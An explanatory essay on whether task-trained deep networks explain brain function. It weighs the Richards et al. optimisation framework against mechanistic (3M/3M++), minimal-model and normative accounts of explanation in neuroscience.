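# Does deep learning help neuroscience explain the brain? Optimisation-based models and mechanistic explanations of learning

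## The proposal to explain the brain by what it optimises

Systems neuroscience studies how groups of neurons give rise to perception, movement and thought. Deep learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, trains large networks of simple computing units to carry out tasks. In *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019), Blake Richards and 31 other neuroscientists and AI researchers proposed explaining brain circuits in the terms engineers use for artificial networks. An engineer chooses what a network should get better at, how its connections should change and how its units are wired, and training then adjusts the connections. The paper had 663 citations in Scopus by March 2026. Its critics mainly worry that a network trained to match the brain may predict brain activity without showing how the brain works or how it learns.

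### Neurons, synapses and artificial networks

A neuron is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, to other cells. The human brain has something like a hundred billion neurons, with about a hundred trillion synapses between them. At a synapse, one neuron makes another more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely (inhibition). Synapses vary in strength, and experience changes it. Neuroscientists call lasting changes in strength plasticity, and generally consider them the physical basis of learning. In the best-known kind, Hebbian plasticity, the change depends on how the activity of the sending and receiving neurons is correlated.

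An artificial neural network is a simplified version of this. Each unit multiplies every input by a number called the connection's weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. It then sends the result to other units, usually in the next of many layers. The weights start out random, so an untrained network does nothing useful. During training, the network receives an example, such as a photograph, and produces an answer. An objective function (also called a loss or cost function) turns the gap between that answer and the right one into a single number that measures how well the network is doing. Every weight then shifts slightly in the direction that improves this number, and the cycle repeats, often millions of times. The result is called a task-trained network.

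*The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired methods in AI, traces four basic ideas of deep learning to neuroscience: units, adjustable connections, nonlinear responses and depth. The mammalian visual system also inspired the convolutional network, which long dominated computer vision. Later advances drew less on neuroscience. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016), the direct forerunner of the 2019 proposal, noted that many of the major advances came from the mathematics of optimisation and had little obvious connection to the brain. The proposal to carry ideas back from AI to neuroscience is therefore less circular than it may seem.

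### Where the classical approach worked

The established way to explain a circuit is neuron by neuron. An experimenter records single cells while an animal looks at something or moves, describes what each cell computes, finds out how the cells connect, and combines these findings into a theory of the circuit. Richards and his co-authors grant that this has worked for some circuits.

Walking, breathing and swimming depend on central pattern generators, circuits that can produce a rhythm without any timing signal from the senses. Marder and Bucher (2001) write in *Central pattern generators and the control of rhythmic movements* that the most convincing demonstration is to take the circuit out of the animal and put it in a dish of salt solution. Many circuits keep up their rhythm there, though some need chemicals that the rest of the nervous system would normally supply. The neurons that work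 a lobster's stomach produce much the same three-beat pattern in the dish as in a freely moving lobster.

In the crab, the cluster of neurons responsible has 26 cells, and about a third of them form the core of the circuit. *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality* describes how this core works. One neuron fires in bursts on its own, and electrical connections tie two others to it, so the three always fire together and act as a pacemaker. They inhibit the remaining six. When the inhibition lifts, the six fire on the rebound, one cell ahead of the other five. Their timing depends on how strongly each is inhibited and on the electrical properties of its membrane. Experimenters worked out the wiring by recording inside the cells and by deleting some of them to see what changed, so they can trace each beat of the rhythm to specific cells and a cause.

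Gaze stabilisation is another success. When the head turns, the vestibulo-ocular reflex turns the eyes the opposite way, so the image on the retina stays still. The most direct pathway is a chain of three neurons from the balance organ of the inner ear through the brainstem to the eye muscles. *Vestibular animal models* reports that the eyes move as fast as the head over the normal range of head movements. According to *Brain inputs to the vestibular nuclei in lampreys*, the same pathway exists in animals from lampreys, which belong to the oldest group of vertebrates, to mammals.

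Explaining how the retina detects motion took longer, and the explanation is less settled. The dendrites (the branches that receive input) of starburst amacrine cells, a type of retinal neuron, respond best to objects moving outward, from the cell body towards the tips. Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Space-time wiring specificity supports direction selectivity in the retina*, reconstructed these cells from electron microscope images and found evidence that a slow type of input cell connects near the cell body and a faster type further out. In a mathematical model, this arrangement was enough to make the dendrites selective for direction. An object moving outward triggers the slow input before the fast one, so the two signals arrive together and add up, while an object moving inward triggers them in the reverse order, so they arrive at different times.

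Removing starburst cells weakens direction selectivity in the cells that receive their input, but *Analogous Convergence of Sustained and Transient Inputs* lists several rival explanations of how starburst dendrites become direction-selective themselves. Hanson, Sethuramanujam and colleagues (2019), in *Retinal direction selectivity in the absence of asymmetric starburst amacrine cell responses*, then made the starburst dendrites of mice non-directional and found the downstream cells hardly affected, which suggests that a second mechanism works in parallel. So even in the retina, the neuron-by-neuron method can leave questions unanswered after half a century of research on the problem.

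### Why critics think it stalls in the cortex

These circuits have cells or cell types that experimenters can identify in different animals, and a function that anyone can state in a sentence. Marder and Bucher wrote that the approach had done best in small invertebrate networks partly because their neurons are easy to identify. *A small systems approach to motor pattern generation* likewise attributes slow progress in mammals to the large number of neurons.

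In *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (2005), Carandini, Demb and colleagues argued that neuroscientists can claim to know what a visual neuron does only when they can predict its response to any image. The oldest model treats the neuron as a filter, a template of light and dark patches that it compares with the image. With a correction for the fact that cells cannot fire at a negative rate or infinitely fast, this model does well on simple stimuli. In one cell of a guinea pig's retina, it captured 81% of the variance in the response to a randomly flickering light. But the filter has to change when the contrast changes, which happens constantly in films of natural scenes.

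In the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first cortical stage of vision, the models did worse. Bruno Olshausen, one of the contributors to the 2005 review, had already put a figure on the shortfall in the title of a talk and book chapter, *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*

Too few recordings may have been part of the trouble then, but that explanation is weaker now. *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* describes a survey of more than 63,000 neurons across six visual areas of the mouse cortex. Richards and his colleagues blame the method, which they doubt will scale. An experimenter can give each cell a role in a circuit of 26. In a circuit of millions, whose cells respond to mixtures of things and change as the animal learns, a list of what each cell responds to may never explain what the circuit does. This is a conjecture. The lack of a complete theory of V1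 after decades is discouraging, but it does not prove that the method cannot produce one.

### Objective function, learning rule, architecture

The designers of an image-recognising network choose its objective function, its learning rule (how each connection changes with experience) and its architecture (the arrangement of the units and their connections). They don't choose what each unit responds to, which is a result of training. Richards and his co-authors recommend that neuroscientists look for the same three components in the brain and treat the responses of neurons as their product.

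A brain area's objective function might be the error in a movement, or how badly the area predicts its next input. No part of the brain has to calculate that number. Marblestone and colleagues give the example of certain forms of Hebbian plasticity, in which each synapse reacts only to the two cells it joins. Mathematically, these amount to finding the main patterns of variation in the input, and hence to minimising the error in reconstructing that input from a few numbers, though no cell measures that error.

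This notion is so broad that almost anything can be described as optimising something, even the path of a thrown ball, which physicists do describe that way. Marblestone and colleagues anticipated this objection and tied their hypothesis to two claims that could turn out false: that the brain has powerful means of adjusting each neuron to serve an outcome of the whole network, and that evolution has shaped which objectives the brain's networks optimise. They expected many objectives, which would differ between brain areas and change as the animal grows. A young brain might first learn to detect faces with a crude inborn cue, such as two dots above a line, and then use what it has learned to tell one expression from another. Their remaining hypothesis was that optimisation takes place within structures already suited to particular problems. The 2016 paper therefore contains most of the 2019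 framework, but the later paper turned a hypothesis about the brain into advice about what neuroscientists should study.

**Learning rules.** The hard part of a learning rule is credit assignment, which means working out how each connection should change so that the whole network does better. The crudest solution, called "twiddle", changes one weight slightly, keeps the change if the objective improves, reverses it if not, and then moves to the next weight. This works, but a network with a million weights needs a million trials to adjust each weight once. Changing all the weights at once is no quicker, because the effect of any one weight is obscured by the effects of the others. Changing the activity of neurons instead is faster, because a brain has far fewer neurons than synapses, but it is still slow in a large network.

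Backpropagation, the standard method in artificial networks, finds the adjustment for every weight in one pass backwards through the network. The network first processes an input forwards, layer by layer. Backpropagation then starts from the error at the output and calculates how much each unit in the last layer contributed to it. It uses those contributions to calculate the contributions of the layer before, and so on back to the beginning. The result is the gradient, the direction of change in all the weights that improves the objective fastest. For any one example, the gradient contains no noise, however large the network.

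Researchers dispute whether neurons could do anything like backpropagation. *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2025) still describes it as biologically implausible, and offers refined versions of random nudging as a closer parallel to learning in animals. The framework requires the brain to have some rule that improves an objective, but that rule need not be backpropagation.

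A network's architecture determines which units can influence which, and so builds in assumptions about the tasks the network will face. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small filters to every patch of an image, so it does not have to learn separately to recognise a cat in the left corner and a cat in the right. Researchers call these built-in assumptions inductive biases. Some inductive bias is unavoidable. The "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning show that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible tasks, so a learner that does better than average on some tasks must do worse on others.

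One can therefore judge a learner only against a task set, meaning the tasks it has to be good at. Richards and colleagues distinguish the tasks that interest AI researchers from the "Brain Set", the tasks that matter for a species' survival and reproduction. Ducklings illustrate how specific these tasks can be. Early on, a duckling stores an image of its parent, and Marblestone and colleagues suggest that it then uses this image to set itself goals that help it learn other skills, such as foraging. A general-purpose learner without this bias would need far more experience to learn the same skills.

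Richards and his co-authors count three components, the objective function, architecture and learning rule, because these are what a designer specifies, or evolution in the case of the brain. Some researchers also count the environment, since a network's final weights depend as much on its training data as on its design. *Beyond the reducing valve* (2026) lists training data with the other three as something for modellers to vary. Marblestone, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, lists the initial state of the weights as well. The environment is outside the brain, but it determines which tasks matter to the animal and supplies the experience on which the learning rule operates. Leaving it off the list is partly a matter of convention, but it means that the three components cannot predict what any particular neuron will do without the animal's history.

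### The compactness argument

Much of the case for studying how a network is set up and trained, rather than the trained network itself, comes from *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* by Lillicrap and Kording (2019), both of whom also co-authored the framework. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, and students come to understand those lines in a course. After training, the network consists of millions of weights. Its makers can inspect every weight and compute the network's response to any input, but Lillicrap and Kording wrote that nobody could say how it tells a cat from a dog.

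The difference, on their account, is whether a short description exists. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose. Go has no such list. A few principles improve a player, but there is always much more to learn. Image recognition looks more like Go. At the time, researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not make sense of even the shrunken versions.

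Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to the complexity of the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. No general principle yields these facts, so a system that has them must have stored them. The same is true of facts about tens of thousands of other kinds of object.

Lillicrap and Kording use the genome to extend the argument to the brain. Human DNA holds at most six billion bits of information, much of it redundant. That is less than one bit for every ten thousand of the brain's hundred trillion synapses, so genes cannot specify synapses individually. They can specify cell types, large-scale wiring and plasticity rules. Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that these are simple enough for people to understand and communicate, while the synaptic strengths in an adult brain may not be.

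Many neuroscientists hope for something in between, and find encouragement in physics. Temperature and pressure describe a gas well enough for most purposes, even though nobody can list the state of every atom in it. Lillicrap and Kording think the comparison fails for anything as complicated as recognising objects. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and have short memories, whereas each neuron may be unique, with a memory that in effect goes back to the animal's birth.

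This is fairly strong evidence against a short model that sees as well as a person does, but much weaker evidence that the brain's learning rules are short. The code is only 100 lines long because engineers wanted it short and built it on large software libraries. Evolution did not favour brevity in this way, and Marblestone and colleagues themselves describe many things that might alter how a brain learns, from computation inside single dendrites to hundreds of signalling molecules. The genome limits the complexity of the recipe, but at six billion bits that limit is high.

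The pessimism about trained networks may not last either. Lillicrap and Kording allowed that someone might one day understand a network trained on ImageNet, and that brains could have features that make them easier to understand than artificial networks, such as a strongly modular structure. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) reports that when modellers combine the demands of a task with simple biological limits, such as scarce energy and the fact that neurons cannot fire at negative rates, they can get units with interpretable responses that predict the tuning of single neurons. If that holds widely, researchers can learn something about a circuit's algorithm from its responses.

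Richards and his co-authors make a correspondingly modest promise. They offer a compact account of how neural responses emerge, not a compact model of the responses themselves. Someone who knew a monkey's objective functions, learning rules and architecture would still have to simulate the learning, on something like the monkey's own experience, to find out what a given cell in its visual cortex responds to. But as Lillicrap and Kording point out, someone who has only a network's finished weights can use it for the task it already performs, while someone who knows how the network was built and trained can alter that process and work out what will change.

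### Three things a model might explain

Supporters and critics of task-trained networks often ask different questions, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

To explain why neurons respond as they do, a researcher can write a guess about a circuit's purpose as an objective function, build a model that maximises it, and compare the model's responses with recordings. *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* describes this as a common "top-down" approach. Early examples assumed that sensory neurons encode their input with as little loss of information as possible. A good match is some evidence that the neurons respond as they do because those responses serve the assumed goal, but it doesn't show which cells do what.

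The question may instead be how a circuit computes, meaning which parts, in which arrangement, turn the input into the output. In the crab, for example, a pacemaker and neurons that rebound after inhibition produce the rhythm of the stomach. Training alone cannot answer this question. As Song, Yang and Wang (2016) observed in *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks*, training specifies the output a network must produce but not how the network produces it. They therefore treat trained networks as a source of hypotheses about mechanism, which researchers still have to test in the animal.

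Finally, the question may be how synapses change during learning. A trained network is poor evidence about this, because quite different learning rules can produce similar responses. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues compared deep networks with the human brain and concluded that the two may have similar representations (patterns of activity in response to a stimulus) but probably acquire them through fundamentally different mechanisms. If so, a model can closely match recordings of brain activity and still be wrong about how synapses change.

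## What neuroscientists and philosophers require of an explanation

Neuroscientists use the word "explain" in two senses. When they say a model explains half the variance in a neuron's responses, they mean that its predictions account for half of the variation in the recording. The other sense requires more than prediction, since a barometer can predict a storm without explaining why it happens. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2021), finds the two senses confused in the Algonauts project. Its 2019 edition was titled "Explaining the Human Visual Brain", but the project evaluated models by how well they predicted brain activity.

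Much of the argument concerns convolutional networks trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Modellers compare these networks with the ventral visual pathway, a chain of cortical areas from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT) that supports object recognition in monkeys and humans. They show the same pictures to a trained network and to a monkey, then try to predict each recorded neuron's response from a weighted sum of the units in one layer. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, report that layers near the top predict about half the variance in IT, while lower layers are better at predicting earlier areas. Modellers train the network's own weights using only photographs and their labels, and use the neural recordings afterwards to fit the weighted sums.

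### What, how and why

*On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (Levenstein, Alvarez et al., 2020) sorts theories by the question they answer. A descriptive theory states what a phenomenon is. A mechanistic theory states how it arises from the activities and organisation of its parts. A normative theory states why it exists, by naming a goal it serves.

Research on V1 has produced descriptive, mechanistic and normative theories. The descriptive theory is that many V1 cells respond best to a small striped patch with blurred edges, known as a Gabor patch. The mechanistic theory is that such a cell gets its input from several cells in the thalamus, the relay between eye and cortex, whose small round zones of sensitivity combine into a stripe. The normative theory is that tuning cells to such patches lets the brain represent a scene accurately with few spikes.

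The same equations can belong to different classes, depending on how they are used. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley called their equations for the nerve impulse an empirical description of how the membrane's permeability changes over time, but the equations are now a standard example of a mechanistic model.

Levenstein and colleagues connect this scheme with an older one by the vision scientist David Marr. He distinguished the goal of a process (the computational level), the steps that achieve it (the algorithmic level) and the physical parts that carry out the steps (the implementational level). Separating the levels can be useful because the same goal can be achieved in different ways. For example, many algorithms sort a list of numbers, and each can run on different hardware with the same result. For object recognition, the goal might be to name an object whatever its position,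 size or lighting. A normative model starts from such a goal and works down to the solution that would be best given the limits of the parts.

### The mechanistic standard

The philosopher Carl Craver defended the mechanistic standard in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). On this view, an explanation describes the parts that produce a phenomenon, their activities and their organisation. The usual example is the nerve impulse. Channels in the cell membrane open and let charged atoms through. This changes the voltage across the membrane, which opens or closes more channels, producing the impulse.

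Mechanists also distinguish two ways of explaining an event. An etiological explanation, in Thompson's terms, gives the causes that led up to it, as a virus leads to flu, and a constitutive explanation describes the parts at work while it happens. Learning needs both, because it is part of the etiological explanation of how a monkey's visual cortex came to respond as it does, and how learning itself works at the synapses is a constitutive question.

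Kaplan and Craver, in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011), turned the standard into a test for mathematical models, called model-to-mechanism mapping, or 3M. In cognitive and systems neuroscience, a model explains a phenomenon if it meets two conditions:

(a) Its variables correspond to components, activities, properties and organisational features of the mechanism that produces, maintains or underlies the phenomenon.

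(b) The dependencies between these variables, which may be mathematical, correspond to causal relations between the mechanism's components, which may be measurable.

In Kaplan and Craver's view, a model that fails this test only redescribes the phenomenon. One of their examples is the difference-of-Gaussians model, which describes how a cell early in the visual pathway responds to light by subtracting a broad bell curve from a narrow one. The two curves may fit the cell's responses well and still correspond to no particular cells or synapses. Someone who has only the curves cannot predict what would happen if a drug blocked one type of inhibitory cell, because the curves, unlike the parts of a mechanistic model, do not stand for things an experimenter can change.

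The 3M test does not require every detail. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), which quotes the test in full, notes that an explanation need not go down to the atoms. Critics have nonetheless read the mechanists as believing that more detail always makes a better explanation. Craver denies this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. For him and Kaplan, a complete explanation includes all and only the factors that make a difference to why one thing happened rather than a stated alternative.

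On a strict reading of 3M, the object-recognition network fails. Its units don't fire spikes or divide into excitatory and inhibitory types, and information flows through them in only one direction, whereas the real pathway has many feedback connections. Its layers might correspond to cortical areas, but almost none of the components within them correspond to parts of those areas.

### A looser mapping: 3M++

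Cao and Yamins think this reading is stricter than neuroscience itself. Experimenters also leave out most of the cell's details. They average spikes over time, trials or several cells, and draw conclusions about the circuit from the averages. If firing rates are enough for those conclusions, a model made of firing rates cannot fail merely because it has no spikes. To determine which details a model may leave out, Cao and Yamins add two conditions to 3M and call the result 3M++.

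They call one condition "predictively adequate runnable abstraction". The model must take the same kind of input as the real system, run on new examples, and produce the behaviour the researcher wants to explain. The examples must be new because a model could otherwise just store existing data. Running the model shows when it leaves out too much detail. For example, a diagram that represents V4 as a single box may be useful for studying connections between areas, but it cannot take a photograph and name an object in it.

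The other condition, transform similarity, concerns how to match the model to the brain. No two monkeys have the same neurons, so a researcher who wants to compare IT in two monkeys already needs some rule for translating one into the other. Cao and Yamins require the same kind of rule for translating the model into a monkey. For the higher visual areas, they suggest a linear one:

r(x) = a₁s₁(x) + a₂s₂(x) + … + aₘsₘ(x)

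Here r(x) is the response of one neuron in the first monkey to picture x, and s₁(x) to sₘ(x) are the responses of m neurons in the same area of the second monkey. The numbers a₁ to aₘ must stay the same for every picture. To test a network, the researcher replaces the second monkey's neurons with the units of one of its layers.

A good linear match is some evidence that the model has reached the right stage of the visual pathway, because each stage computes something new through nonlinear steps that a weighted sum cannot reproduce. Recordings partly support the choice of a linear rule. V4 in one monkey resembles V4 in another, up to a linear transformation, much more than it resembles IT in the same monkey. Whether two monkeys' areas match completely under a linear rule was still unknown, because no experiment had recorded enough neurons under the same conditions.

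The comparison between monkeys also limits how well we can expect a model to do. One monkey predicts another imperfectly, so a model meets the standard if it predicts a monkey as well as another monkey does. Cao and Yamins cite unpublished work that put the correlation between monkeys at about 0.8, against about 0.7 for the network, and conclude that the network captures about 87% of the explainable variance. Dividing 0.7 by 0.8 and squaring the result gives about 77%, so the figure depends on how one corrects for the imperfect correlation between monkeys.

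Some accurate models fail 3M++. Researchers trained a seven-layer network to reproduce how a single large neuron in the cortex turns its inputs into spikes. The network predicts the spikes well, but the neuron does not contain seven subsystems in a row, and the network's weights don't correspond to anything in the cell. Networks that predict how a protein folds fail for the same reason. A network with one very large layer would also fail, even if it recognised objects as well as a deep network does. In theory, such a network can approximate anything a deep network computes, but the translation from its single layer to a chain of cortical areas would be nothing like the translation from one monkey's brain to another's.

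Cao and Yamins conclude that the object-recognition network passes. It takes photographs as input, its layers match successive brain areas in order, and researchers would use the same matching rule to compare two animals. Cao and Yamins grant that the fit is imperfect and that a complete mechanistic account would need a network that predicts a monkey's neural responses as well as another monkey's responses do. Such a network will probably need feedback connections.

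This is a reasonable defence against the complaint that the network is too simple, but it leaves clause (b) of 3M poorly tested. A match between a layer and V4 shows that their responses are similar, but not that the layer's connections to the next layer do what V4's connections to IT do. Running the model shows that its parts are sufficient to recognise objects, but the brain may use other means. Testing this requires changing activity in V4 and checking whether IT changes as the model predicts.

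The linear rule also allows too much, as Cao and Yamins themselves point out. IT contains large clusters of cells that respond to faces. A weighted sum can make a rare kind of response common or a common one rare, so two areas could match under the rule and still have very different proportions of face cells.

Cao and Yamins also suspect that, for much of the brain, Marr's middle level contains no short, readable algorithm with steps that make sense in psychological terms, though many readers expect one. There may be firing rates, connections and an outcome, with no simpler description in between. If so, researchers who insist on finding such an algorithm will reject good mechanistic models for lacking one, even though the brain has none either.

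### Explanations that leave the mechanism out

Other philosophers think that some explanations work because they ignore the mechanism. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, discusses why neurons with very different molecular machinery can show the same relation between input current and firing rate. Mathematicians can reduce the equations for many such cells to one simple equation, the Ermentrout–Kopell model. The reduction explains the shared behaviour by showing that the differences between the cells don't matter to it. Listing more ion channels would make the explanation worse, because the channels vary from cell to cell. Philosophers call this a minimal-model explanation, and Ross argues that 3M does not accommodate it.

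Chirimuuta's *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014) raises a similar difficulty using computations that recur across the brain. One of these is normalisation, in which a neuron's response is divided by the combined activity of its neighbours. Many circuits do something like this, probably with different biophysics. A researcher can explain why they do it by showing that the operation encodes information efficiently, and this explanation holds whatever cells carry it out. In *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (2020), Chirimuuta describes such models as explaining what a neuron computes and why it computes that function rather than another.

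Mechanists reply, as Thompson summarises, that an analysis that breaks a capacity down into simpler operations is a "mechanism sketch". It shows how the brain could do something, and further work has to show how it actually does it. Defenders of non-causal explanation answer that the sketch is sometimes enough to answer the question. For example, studying the synapses of one circuit reveals little about why normalisation occurs in so many circuits.

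How-possibly explanations can still change what people believe. In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) use the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of token move around a grid. The tokens end up in separate blocks even if each moves only when fewer than a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. The model refutes the claim that segregation requires strong prejudice, though it does not show how any real city became segregated. Suzuki and Sugawara think language models can likewise refute claims about what a child must be born knowing to learn grammar. They use 3M++ to test the stronger claim that language models explain how people actually process language, and conclude that current models fail.

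The object-recognition network has had this kind of success. Around 2010, many researchers suspected that predicting responses high in the visual pathway would require feedback connections, precise spike timing or more complicated model neurons. A network with none of these features predicted the responses fairly well, which showed that the features are largely unnecessary for recognising an object at a glance, though the brain may still use them.

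The case for treating the network as a minimal model is weaker. Ross's example works because mathematical analysis shows that a whole class of cells behaves the same way for the same reason. One trained network cannot show that the details of neurons don't matter to object recognition. That would take many different networks, and brains, that reach similar solutions, and some account of why they do.

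### Must someone understand the model?

Critics often complain that explaining the brain with a deep network replaces one black box with another. Chirimuuta (2020) states the complaint carefully, using a criterion from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who counts a theory as intelligible if scientists can see its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. The old linear model of a visual neuron easily meets this criterion, because anyone looking at it can see that more light in the excitatory part of the cell's receptive field means a stronger response.

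Later models were more accurate but lost some of this clarity. Adding inhibition between neurons improved predictions, but the models still did badly on natural scenes. Convolutional networks did much better. One from Surya Ganguli's laboratory learned from 25 minutes of film to predict the responses of the retina's output cells, and a version trained only on flickering noise also made fairly good predictions for natural scenes. But nobody can write down the function that such a network has learned and see what follows from it.

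Chirimuuta thinks this trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility will last. Early models were intelligible because they were linear, made their assumptions explicit, could be drawn as a simple wiring diagram and gave the scientist a formula. They were inaccurate for much the same reasons, since real neurons compute a complicated function. Even if engineers could extract the exact equation from a trained network, it would have too many terms for a person to see how changing one would alter the result.

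The claim concerns only networks used as a mathematical tool for fitting neural responses, whose units do not represent anything in the brain. People who quote it tend to forget this limit. Chirimuuta sets aside networks meant to mirror the structure of the ventral pathway, although some uses of those have the same problem. The claim therefore mostly does not apply to the object-recognition network, whose makers say that its layers correspond to brain areas.

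According to Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Craver and Kaplan took the opposite view in 2020, that a model can explain even if people barely understand it. Craver gave a reason in his 2007 book, writing that the "pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". A feeling of insight is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is correct. Thompson makes the same point by imagining a message from aliens that contains a true explanation no human can follow. The explanation would still be true, although nobody could use it until somebody learned to follow it.

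The two sides are closer than they look. Chirimuuta agrees that an opaque network can explain in one sense, since it can be used to work out what a neuron would have done if the picture had been different. But in that paper, such a network doesn't give the scientist understanding, which often comes from simplifications that are strictly false. The two sides disagree about whether a false but graspable model achieves something that a true but incomprehensible one does not. According to the *BJPS Review of Books*, Chirimuuta's later book, *The Brain Abstracted*, goes further by treating rival frameworks as different simplifications of the brain, none of them more realistic than the others.

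For a working neuroscientist, the mechanists seem right that a true model shouldn't be rejected for being hard to understand, and Chirimuuta seems right that understanding a model makes it more useful. Errors are hard to fix in a model that nobody understands. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an article in the neuroscience magazine *The Transmitter*, describes a network trained on simulated orbits that could predict how planets move but had not found the laws that govern them. Someone who knows those laws knows where to look for the error when a prediction fails.

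### Explaining a system by its goal

In the companion paper, Cao and Yamins argue that knowing what demands shaped a network is another way to make it intelligible. They start with Bruno Olshausen and David Field's work on V1, which trained a one-layer network to reproduce pictures while keeping its total activity low. The network developed units with striped, Gabor-like patches that nobody had built in. The demands for accuracy and economy may explain why V1 has cells of this kind.

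The object-recognition network predicts V1 even more accurately. Cao and Yamins take this to mean that V1 is best understood as the front end of a deeper system that must recognise objects, not simply as an efficient encoder of pictures. This answers a "why" question about V1 without having to understand what each unit does.

The answer is better when there are fewer ways to do the task. Cao and Yamins picture every possible setting of a network's weights as a point on a landscape, where height is how well the network does the task. If there is one peak, any system that does the task well has to look much like the one on the peak, and the task explains its features. If there are many peaks far apart, the task explains only that the system ended up on one of them, and which one is an accident of history. Some researchers argue that harder tasks leave fewer peaks, and they can test this by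 training many networks. The task must also resemble what the animal needs to do. A monkey has to recognise objects, but it never has to sort photographs into a thousand labelled categories.

Richards and his co-authors compare their 2019 framework with the theory of natural selection. Biologists have no short description of all living things, but they have a short account of how living things came to be as they are. Offspring vary, they inherit traits, and some traits lead to more descendants than others. Nobody could deduce a giraffe from this without knowing the history of its ancestors and their surroundings, yet most people would say the theory explains giraffes. In the same way, the framework would explain neurons' responses without describing each one.

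The comparison with natural selection is good as far as the form of the explanation goes, because a short account of a process can explain a complicated product. But biologists accept natural selection partly because they can check its steps, for example by breeding animals to see what offspring inherit and counting which ones survive. The learning rule is one of the framework's three components, and nobody yet knows for certain what it is in the brain. The analogy is a reason to find out, but it isn't evidence about what the rule is.

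Selection and backpropagation also work differently. Thompson mentions a distinction between selective mechanisms, such as natural selection, and instructive ones, such as teaching. Mutations occur whether or not they would help, and selection keeps the useful ones, whereas backpropagation calculates which change would help before making it. If the brain learns by trying random changes and keeping the good ones, it resembles evolution more closely than it resembles the networks that inspired the framework.

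One objection to all such explanations is that stories about optimality are easy to invent. If an animal falls short of the best solution, the theorist can add a cost that makes its behaviour optimal. For example, A. David Redish and colleagues found that rats looking for food stay too long at feeding sites and accept offers with excessive delays if their goal is to get as much food as possible. Adding a hidden cost to the objective function made this behaviour optimal. Levenstein and colleagues, who include Redish, reply that later behavioural experiments and brain recordings found evidence of that cost, which works something like regret at leaving an option behind. The added cost was legitimate because the researchers looked for evidence of it beyond the behaviour it was invented to explain.

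This objection is fairly weak against the object-recognition network, because its trainers chose the objective without fitting it to recordings. But modellers can try many objectives and keep whichever predicts the brain best. A fair test would compare rival objectives on the same architecture and check their predictions on neurons or animals that weren't used to choose between them.

A second worry is that a system may only behave as if it optimised. In mammals, a group of neurons in the hypothalamus keeps body temperature steady, and one can describe the system as minimising the difference between the actual temperature and a target. But a plain feedback loop would do this without searching for the best solution. The distinction hardly matters for explaining why the system exists, since evolution may have favoured animals whose loops kept them at the right temperature, but it matters a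 great deal for claims about learning. Researchers can test such claims by changing the task. A circuit that improves its performance by adjusting its synapses should move towards a new solution, whereas one fixed by evolution will keep producing the old one.

Ancestry is the third problem. In mammals, the light-sensitive cells sit at the back of the retina, behind the cells that carry their signals away. The fibres that carry the signals have to pass out through the retina, which leaves a blind spot. Octopus eyes, which evolved separately, have the cells the other way round and no blind spot. No reasonable goal for an eye would predict the mammalian design. Theorists usually reply by treating ancestry as a constraint and asking for the best eye that evolution could reach from where it started. That is sensible, and it fits the framework, which has architecture as one of its three components.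 But the more of the design a theorist puts into the constraints, the less the goal explains, until history explains nearly all of it.

Levenstein and colleagues argue that these failures are useful because the gap between a system and the optimum can point to a goal or constraint that nobody had thought of. Finding a system near the optimum is also informative, as with the light-sensitive rod cells in the cat's eye, which come close to the physical limit for any detector. On this view, a normative model is a benchmark as well as an explanation, and researchers can use it without believing that the brain is optimal.

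Even if a normative explanation answers all three objections, it doesn't meet 3M, because it gives no parts and no causal relations between them. Cao and Yamins want both a normative and a mechanistic explanation of the visual pathway, in which the network supplies the parts and its training task explains why they are there.

### Five guidelines, and the disputes they leave open

Colaço and colleagues, a group of philosophers and neuroscientists that includes Craver, came out of a 2024 workshop in Paris with the conclusion that "do deep networks explain the visual system?" is a badly posed question. They suggest five guidelines for a better one:

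1. Define "explanation". Someone who wants an accurate description of causes will count every mismatch against the network. Someone who wants greater understanding may forgive many of them.
2. Specify what the model is supposed to explain. How the eye turns light into signals, how neurons respond, how people recognise objects and how they see colour all call for different explanations.
3. Specify which features of the model are meant to hold in the brain. Nobody claims that V4 has as many neurons as a network layer has units. A modeller may attribute the network's hierarchy to the brain without attributing its learning rule.
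4. Ask how much a model explains, because no single one explains everything. Even the nerve impulse takes several models, from the structure of ion channels to equations for the voltage across the membrane.
5. Say what has to be intelligible, and to whom. It could be the network itself or the mapping from network to brain, and people who train networks every day may find them less mysterious than outsiders do.

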